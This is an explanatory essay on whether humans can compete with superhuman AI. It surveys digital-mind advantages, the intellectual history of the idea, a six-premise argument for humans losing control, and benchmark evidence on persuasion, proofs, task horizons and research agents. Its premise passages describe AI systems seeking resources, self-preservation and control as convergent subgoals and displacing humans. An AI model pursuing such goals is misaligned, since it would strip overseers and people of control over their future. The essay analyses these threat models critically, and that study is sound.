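# Whether humans can compete with superhuman AI: the advantages of digital minds and what they mean for human control

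## The claim that AI will outcompete humans, and where it came from

Some researchers argue that future AI systems will outcompete humans because they will think better than people. As software, they will also be able to do things no organism can, such as copy themselves exactly or move to a faster machine. These researchers predict that people will lose ground to AI wherever both need the same things, and will eventually lose control of their own future.

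To outcompete a rival means to take so much of a shared resource that the rival shrinks, disappears or survives only on the winner's terms. The definition includes the last possibility because several of the people who claimed that AI will outcompete humans expected humans to live on in some dependent state.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, or ASI, outperforms humans, though definitions differ on which humans and by how much. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold. The strictest definition in current use, from *From AGI to ASI* by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), requires a system that beats large groups of human experts in virtually all domains. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated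 experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and an ASI that does better in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build an ASI and let it solve the problem, and no machine would ever count as superhuman. AlphaGo doesn't meet this definition because it is superhuman only at the board game Go.

The same group considered and dropped a higher bar, under which a system would count as an ASI once it performed as well alone as with a large group of humans helping. They thought this bar could mislead people, because even when humans add nothing to the thinking, somebody still has to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

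A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. An instance is one running copy of a model. A single ASI might consist of millions of instances at once, so "an AI" can mean something closer to a population than an individual. Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals include what is good for humans. A digital advantage is an ability a mind has because it runs as software, regardless of how intelligent it is.

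### Capability and digital advantage

The advantages of being digital are distinct from greater capability, though people who discuss superhuman AI often confuse them. If a program had exactly the abilities of an average office worker, its owner could run a thousand copies by the evening, pause them over the weekend and restore any of them from a backup, but none of this would make the program cleverer.

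Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) uses "digital mind" for any mind that runs on a computer, including an "upload", a hypothetical human mind moved into software. An upload would have the same intellect as the person it came from, so any advantage it had over that person would come from being digital. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking every year, and concludes that it would outcompete any mind "with equal skills and resources".

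That condition matters because humans hold the land, the factories, the governments and the bank accounts, and a lead of one month in twelve is little guide to who would win a contest in which one side starts with nearly everything. Sotala defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and distinguishes it from "optimization power", which also counts an agent's allies and resources and its ability to get more of them. In his account, digital minds become dangerous when, as a group, they have more optimization power than humanity and very different goals. Exceptional intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching that level of power.

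The table compares three lists of the advantages of digital minds. Sotala groups them into four categories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom names ten in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), five of hardware and five of software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints that passage. Genewein and colleagues name six. Matching items share a row, except that Bostrom's entry on reliability, lifespan and sensors is split across two rows.

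| | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and scale of processing | Superior serial power; increased parallel power | Speed of computational elements; internal communication speed; number of computational elements | Internal processing speed |
| Memory | Increased memory | Storage capacity | Working memory capacity and memorization |
| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
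| Sharing what one copy has learned | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of (learning) experiences |
| Taking in and sending out information | Superior communication | Sensors | Input/output speed |
| Durability | – | Reliability, lifespan | Substrate independence |
| Self-modification | Improving algorithms; designing new mental modules; modifiable motivation systems | Editability; new modules, modalities and algorithms | – |
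| Unity of purpose among copies | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | – |
| Freedom from human faults of reasoning | Biases from computational limits or false assumptions; human-centric biases; socially motivated cognition | – | – |

All three lists contain speed, memory, copying and shared learning. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are based on the same fact, that software is a file any sufficiently powerful computer can run. The lists show what follows from that fact but don't measure how much each advantage would help in a contest.

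The gaps have simple explanations. Genewein and colleagues include only advantages that grow as computers become more powerful, and they treat self-improvement and collectives of AI systems separately, as possible routes from AGI to ASI. Only Sotala includes human bias, and it is doubtful that this belongs under digital advantages, since a biological mind with better reasoning habits would have the same benefit. He also warns that, while copying needs only enough hardware, most of his other non-hardware advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and he leaves open whether they will be.

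### History of the claim

The idea that machines might succeed people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer who spent four years in New Zealand, got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century. On 13 June 1863, he published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pseudonym Cellarius. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote. He contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants, and suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for organisms.

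Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need them to feed and repair them and to build new machines. But he conceded that machines might one day learn to reproduce without human help, since it was in people's interest to make that possible. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine in the world, though it is hard to tell how serious he was, since he also imagines steam engines courting.

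The British mathematician I. J. Good explained why the gap might open quickly, which Butler had not. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good began the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

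Good also thought the machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes both this forecast and the proviso. Later writers kept Good's mechanism but worried more about the outcome. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's explosion and presents it as a possible catastrophe that their institute aimed to make less likely.

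The roboticist Hans Moravec returned to the evolutionary argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), where he argued that a much faster process of cultural and technological change might completely replace evolution by DNA, random mutation and natural selection. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that the handover would be complete when machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, a condition close to Butler's. His early forecast was too optimistic. In the 1978 essay, he suggested that machines could match humans "perhaps by the next decade", but in *The Age of Robots* (1993) he moved the date for robots with general human competence to between 2030 and 2040.

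Moravec was also not alarmed. In passages from a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, he described robots spreading back toward Earth from space and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." But he also called the robots "a continuation of us", whose arrival would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does. He accepted the prediction that worries other people but denied that it describes a loss. Evidence about computers cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what is worth preserving.

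In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete with fully developed AI. His remark gave the evolutionary contrast its widest audience, but Bostrom's book, published a few months earlier, contributed more to the argument. It replaced a general contrast between fast machines and slow organisms with separate mechanisms that critics can examine one at a time. Bostrom also supported his premises about intelligence with an analogy to other apes. Humans differ from them in minor ways in brain volume and wiring, and those differences had enormous consequences, so he expected the far larger differences possible for machines to have even more profound ones.

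Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, had long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain. In May 2023 he left Google and announced that he had changed his mind, partly because copies of one model can pass on what they learn in a way people cannot. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that, at a conference that week, Hinton found it conceivable that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He added that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, which would be a temporary form of the dependence Butler described.

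The most recent prominent version came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, in a long post on X on 22 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since the nineteenth century, with help from the company's model Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out the argument Wang built on this news. Wang argued that when models began to solve the hardest problems of a demanding school mathematics competition in December 2024, they already had more raw intelligence than most office work requires, but a lack of context and know-how held them back. Two years of work on that problem produced strong systems for coding and cybersecurity. Because AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, he concluded, models will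 be intelligent enough to automate all of it and to improve themselves, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

Wang found it hard to imagine that people could keep control over unconstrained self-improvement. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it "equally hard to imagine" that they could keep control over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He rejected a "handover" of society to AI. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that a day later he added that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to a call by Meta's chief executive for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers.

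The post is good evidence of what a senior figure in the industry believes, but weaker evidence that he is right. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described Alpöge's proof as unverified, and on 25 November Outlook India still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Even if the proof is correct, Wang's reasoning has a gap. He ranks mathematics and AI research on a single scale of intellectual difficulty, but a proof needs no laboratory, and he names "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" as the remaining obstacles. These may take longer to overcome in fields where an experiment takes months. "1000x smarter" also has no unit of measurement, and on control, Wang says what he can imagine but doesn't explain how control would fail.

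### The argument in six premises

None of these authors set out every step. Put together, their reasoning comes to this:

1. AI systems will exceed humans in the abilities that decide contests, such as planning, invention and persuasion.
2. Digital advantages will multiply that lead.
3. Humans will be unable to close the gap.
4. AI systems and humans will want the same resources.
5. The stronger competitor for a shared resource then displaces the weaker one.
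6. Neither law, nor alignment, nor human leverage (what people can withhold from AI systems or make them lose) will prevent this.

Therefore humans will lose control, in the sense of being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

The first premise is mainly empirical, and tests of AI systems bear on it directly. It is also partly conceptual, because it depends on which abilities decide contests between humans and AI, and skill at Go, for example, decides very little. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, insist that an artificial superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent and would remain subject to physical and mathematical limits.

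Digital minds have the advantages in the second premise almost by virtue of being software, but the size of those advantages is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the task. A thousand copies of a mediocre chess player would probably still lose to a champion, whereas a thousand copies of a competent clerk would get through a thousand times the paperwork. Because of these advantages, showing that machines will never be much cleverer than humans would not be enough to refute the conclusion. If AI systems only ever matched people in ability, the first premise would fail as written, but their speed and numbers might still put them ahead.

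The third premise is empirical, and is more about how fast humans and AI systems improve than about how they compare now. People also benefit from better computers, but Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately, widening the gap as computing power grows.

The fourth premise is partly conceptual and partly empirical. The conceptual part is instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal, malicious or not, gives an agent reason to acquire resources and keep itself in existence. Hinton made the same point about control, which he called "a very good subgoal" because it helps with all the others. Whether the systems that companies train will pursue goals this persistently is an empirical question, as is how much their needs, chiefly electricity and hardware, will conflict with human ones.

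Premise five holds only under certain assumptions, though much of the argument's force comes from the impression that it is a law of nature. Models in ecology and economics predict displacement under some assumptions and coexistence under others. Assessing the premise therefore requires stating those assumptions and finding out empirically whether they would hold between people and machines. Butler's horses and dogs, for example, survived even though their owners outclassed them, but they lived on their owners' terms.

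The sixth premise is a prediction about politics and engineering. If law, alignment or leverage turns out to be sufficient alone, the conclusion does not follow, so supporters of the argument have a lot to prove. They reply that the safeguards have to hold for every powerful system, year after year, while the systems improve.

A long chain of premises also weakens a conclusion more than it may seem. Someone who gives each of the six a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together only about 26% (0.8⁶). This figure doesn't estimate the overall danger, because people could also lose control without a contest over resources, for instance by handing one decision after another to systems that do the job better. Wang's objection to a "handover" applies to that route at least as well as to the six premises.

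## What counts as superhuman, and where AI systems stand against people

The first premise is that AI systems will exceed humans in the abilities that decide contests. Whether they already do depends partly on what "exceed" means, since a system can beat people in one domain or in nearly all of them, and it can beat a single person or an organisation.

| | Better than one person | Better than an organisation |
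|---|---|---|
| In one domain | A chess program that beats the world champion | A system that solves a problem on which a whole research field has failed |
| Across the board | A system that outperforms the leading individual in nearly every field | A system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in nearly every field |

Google DeepMind's definition of ASI, which compares AI with tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years, belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. So does the stricter test that Google DeepMind rejected, in which adding humans no longer improves the result. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with the best a group could achieve, whether that comes from its most gifted member or from a team of the ideal size. This matters because adding people helps with some tasks, such as searching a forest, but not with others, such as running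 a mile, where a group can be no faster than its quickest member.

"One person" is vague too, since that person could be average or the best in the world. In the DeepMind scheme, a system that reaches expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would fall between AGI and ASI.

The Legg-Hutter score is a formal measure behind these informal labels. It averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose. The score is Σ 2^(−K) × V, where V is the agent's expected reward on a task and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can compute it, but it captures what some people mean by "general intelligence". It is less useful for judging whether people can compete with AI, because they compete on particular tasks, and an agent with a high average can still do poorly on some of them. Genewein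 and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many things, but they accept that real systems may have jagged profiles, far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

Nobody has tested an AI system against tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Nearly all the evidence concerns single domains, and most of it compares systems with individuals.

### Persuasion

Persuasion helps decide elections, funding and many disputes inside organisations, so it is one of the abilities the first premise depends on. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and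 then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points. Professional canvassers, tested later, trailed the AI systems by 5.9 points. None of the 318 human persuaders had an estimated effect higher than the AI average.

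The researchers then looked for the source of the AI systems' lead. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. Coaching 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written brought no statistically clear improvement, and AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect more closely (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75).

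The AI systems were therefore about as good as elite debaters at arguing, and far faster. Most of their measured lead is a digital advantage, which falls under the second of the six premises. The distinction matters little to the person being persuaded, because companies have no commercial reason to slow their chatbots down. But it makes this result weaker evidence of superhuman insight into people than it first appears.

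The lead carried over to behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the shift produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A second decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first, showed no effect from either. The participants were also strangers to the persuader, had volunteered for a paid study and heard from only one side. In a political campaign, opponents can use AI too, and the researchers point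 out that reaching people often matters more than how persuasive each message is.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The mathematical result that prompted Alexandr Wang's post in November 2026 is better supported than some press coverage suggested. Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement that they have "full confidence" in the proof.

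Before the certification, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the reviewers checked this separately, using two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Several proof checkers then validated the argument, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge says his method also proves a generalised version.

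The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. As of early December, no journal had published a readable account of it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether its $1 million prize, whose rules predate modern AI, could be awarded for such a proof.

According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he modelled his argument on a result that Sergei Stepanov proved in 1969, a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that doesn't work on whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a series of transformations and that Claude calculated how many the argument needed. He admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude supplied. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he did not think "any human was about to find this" (Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims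 Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). In the same report, however, the mathematician Nestor Guillen said that Alpöge's back-and-forth with Claude showed AI working "more like a tool".

Specialists had failed at this problem since 1859, so the proof is the nearest thing on record to an AI system outdoing an organisation in one domain. The comparison is loose, because those specialists worked mostly apart and across generations, and the proof came from a mathematician who used an AI system but chose the approach himself. One success also doesn't show how often a comparable effort would fail. Finally, a machine can check a finished mathematical proof within a day even when no person can follow it, and very little other work can be checked this way.

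### How long a task AI can finish, and how reliably

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to ordinary work. Its staff collect tasks, mainly in software, and time people doing them. They let a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the time people take. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon".

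By this measure, progress has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published a new version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

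The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Lee notes that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and without harder ones nobody could tell where its limit was. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) changed its collection in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The November version adds much longer tasks, which eases the shortage of hard tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them.

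A model also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. METR publishes a second figure at 80% reliability, and those horizons are much shorter. Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and that its odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. It would then have an 80% chance of success, or odds of four to one, on a 10-hour task, and a 99% chance on a task of about 24 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any curve of this kind, and it matters most for work made up of many steps. Someone who relies on five tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, gets all five right only a third of the time.

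If the trend is real, the gap is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that AI is overtaking people, because unreliability would delay AI systems but not stop them. Witkin severely criticises the measure in *Against the METR graph* but accepts that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. If so, and if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 80% figure in the illustration would reach 40 hours about seven months after the 50% figure does, and the 99% figure about two years after.

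Critics answer that the tasks are too tidy for the trend to mean much. Witkin lists limitations that METR's researchers acknowledge. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment about what counts as a good result. No task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A contest with people would usually be the opposite in all four respects.

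Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and disputes the rate of growth. Using data that OpenAI released about its internal research work, he argues that the length of the real tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, and he concludes that the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is widening. The evidence covers only a few months, and Naam used little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. Still, workplace evidence is more relevant here than benchmark results, because a contest for resources would take place in the workplace. If he is right, the seven months in the illustration above are much too short.

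### Judgment and blind spots

Research is a good place to test whether success on checkable tasks carries over to other work, because it involves both. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. The team gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and six days, including a one-day extension. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

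The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran them. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Nine of the eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers failed anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not rethink their approach. They finished with more than half their budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

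Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew a machine had written the work. The team repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. METR's November update gives similar evidence from different tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

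These results are hard to reconcile with Wang's claim, reported by Raj, that AI now lacks know-how, plumbing and experimentation rather than intelligence. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the plumbing worked, but the agents lacked a sense of when a question deserved more effort and when an answer was good enough. Wang could reply that this is a kind of know-how, which people acquire through years of apprenticeship and models will acquire through training. That may be right, but "know-how" would then cover much of what people mean by good judgment, and an AI that lacked only know-how would still lack a lot.

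METR compares AI agents with human researchers by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains, METR tested this on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of speed. Six models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between zero and $3,300, and the best, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. But Kirgis and colleagues list a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents running a large automated search on the same kind of task reportedly beat the human baseline. Whether agents or people do better may depend on small changes in the set-up,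 such as how much searching the agents can do.

A system can also have a serious weakness in the domain where it is superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023 by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained only to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played badly enough that human amateurs could easily beat it. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated training against such attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held against newly trained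 attackers.

The episode shows that a system can be superhuman on average against ordinary opponents and still have a weakness that far less skilled opponents can exploit. This may not be very reassuring, because the attackers needed a great many practice games against a copy of the system, and another machine found the flaw. People in a real conflict might not have the access or the time to do the same.

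### What extra ability can buy

In some contests, greater intelligence gives no advantage. Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if both players play correctly, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old who knows the game.

In other domains, ability helps but its benefit soon shrinks. Weather forecasting is the standard example because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for about d × log₂(E/e) days, where e is the initial error and E is the largest error a user can tolerate. Halving the initial error adds only d days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and the real gain would be smaller because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Better reasoning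 cannot replace the missing measurements. Parts of politics and economics may be like this, in which case events would often surprise a superhuman strategist, as they do human strategists.

Games such as chess and Go are at the other extreme, because a modest advantage in each of many moves adds up to near-certain victory. Under the Elo rating system for chess, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, which is 91% for a lead of 400 points and 99% for a lead of 800. Research can reward ability even more steeply, since a slight difference in ability can decide whether someone finds a proof or has nothing. War, business and politics combine long chains of decisions, in which the advantages of skill accumulate, with luck, chaos and positions that no amount of skill can save.

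Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind any superintelligence:

- Physics restricts how fast signals travel, how much energy a computation needs and how much information fits into a given space.
- Some experiments, for example on living organisms or whole economies, run in real time because nobody can simulate them precisely enough.
- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to make.
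- Measurements have finite precision, so there is always something an agent doesn't know or can't steer.
- Some problems need more computation than any practical machine can supply.
- Logic leaves certain questions without an answer that any procedure could find.

The six limits rule out an all-powerful machine, but they protect humans less than one might hope, because they apply to people too. How far AI could outperform people depends on the gap between human performance and the limit, and in most fields nobody knows how large that gap is. The limits on computation, for instance, mostly concern worst cases. Finding the best route for a thousand deliveries may be out of reach, but a haulage firm only needs a better route than its competitor's. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, for example, and they think AI is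 unlikely to level off near human intelligence.

The limits imposed by real time and physical manipulation help humans most. They slow down anything that depends on factories, laboratories or crops, however clever the planner is. The contests described in this section all took place on a screen, so they provide little evidence about such work. Genewein and colleagues deliberately leave out forecasts about robots.

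### How far the first premise holds

On this evidence, the first premise is already true of some abilities in some settings, such as persuading strangers by text and finding certain proofs, but unproven for others. How much that matters depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. An AI system that excels at engineering but cannot choose a worthwhile question still needs a person to choose it, so that person keeps some power over the outcome. But where better engineering is enough to win, the system's poor judgment about research questions gives people no protection.

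The premise is also a forecast, and the strongest reason to doubt it is that the way developers train these systems may not produce good judgment. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and developers reward the good ones, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes years to show. For AI systems to acquire good judgment, either skill at checkable tasks must spread to other tasks by itself, or somebody must find a substitute for automatic checking.

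One possible substitute is an AI judge. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. If models can recognise good research before they can produce it, developers could reward them for producing work the judge approves of, and the gap might close quickly. But both papers in the experiments were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Finding out whether AI judges can recognise good research would require testing them on good and bad papers together.

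Grand strategy and governing a country would be harder still, since a decision's results may take decades to appear and nobody can rerun it. AI systems may therefore reach superhuman level last in these abilities, which are also among those that matter most for who ends up in control. But the human standard in these fields is low, because statesmen and generals have to learn from the same few, slow and ambiguous results.

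## Speed of thought and action

Judgment may be the last ability in which AI systems overtake people, but the digital advantages in the second premise multiply whatever ability a system already has. Speed is the simplest of these advantages, because a program does the same work sooner on a faster computer.

### From clock cycles to words

The usual argument that machines can think faster than humans starts with hardware. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted by AI Impacts, Bostrom says that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second. Computers can exchange signals at the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast.

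Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, signals can take at most five milliseconds each way, so a brain made of nerve fibres can be no more than about 60 centimetres across. With the same time limit, a machine that communicated at the speed of light could be about 1,500 kilometres across, which Bostrom compares to the size of a dwarf planet.

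Brains make up for slow parts by using many of them at once. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second involves at most about a hundred sequential steps. That is enough to recognise a face, but not to do a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

Neither hardware ratio measures how much faster an AI thinks, because a single clock cycle accomplishes very little. A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chips run through dozens of layers of calculation in order, using billions of weights, and they normally can't start the next token until they have finished the last. If a model produces 100 tokens a second, or about 75 English words, on chips that run at two billion cycles a second, each word takes about 27 million cycles. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute takes 0.375 seconds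 per word, long enough for a neuron to fire at most 75 times. The model therefore produces words about 28 times as fast as the speaker, even though its chips cycle ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire.

Chips also spend much of that time fetching numbers from memory rather than calculating. If a model needs 100 gigabytes of weights for each token and the chip's memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second, the model can write no more than 50 tokens a second for one user, whatever the clock rate. Cerebras and Groq build chips with the memory on the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* explains that the much higher memory bandwidth allows speeds that ordinary AI chips cannot reach.

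Models read faster than they write because the whole input text is available from the start, so chips can process all its tokens in parallel. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books within seconds.

### Measured speeds

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists output speeds of roughly 50 to 140 tokens a second for the models with the highest scores on its intelligence index. The fastest model on the list, Celeris-1, reaches 1,581, but it has no score on the index. Specialised chips can make capable models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, nearly seven times what cloud services achieve with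 ordinary chips. OpenAI and Cerebras are both advertising a product, and Ultrafast's typical speed may be lower than the "up to" figures. Still, OpenAI made an existing model many times faster by changing the hardware it runs on, which nobody can do for a person.

A Finnish analysis of 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute (described in The New York Times, 2024). The other human figures in the table come from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which surveys how much information people process when they type, talk, read or play games. The reading speeds assume about five bits per word.

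| | Words per minute | Multiple of speaking speed |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 0.3 |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 0.75 |
| Speaking, as a narrator | 160 | 1 |
| Reading | about 340–540 | 2–3 |
| Leading models, standard service | about 2,300–6,300 | 14–39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to about 34,000 | 210 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | about 44,000 | 275 |

These rates overstate the speed of models that reason before they answer. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 writes 94 tokens a second, but on the same leaderboard it takes about ten and a half minutes to complete a response. It writes the visible answer, about 500 tokens, in the last five seconds. That averages about 36 words a minute over the whole response, which is slower than an average typist who already knows what to write. At its lowest setting, the model responds in 17 seconds, but its score on the intelligence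 index falls from 59 to 35. Current AI systems therefore use much of their speed to improve their answers rather than to deliver them sooner.

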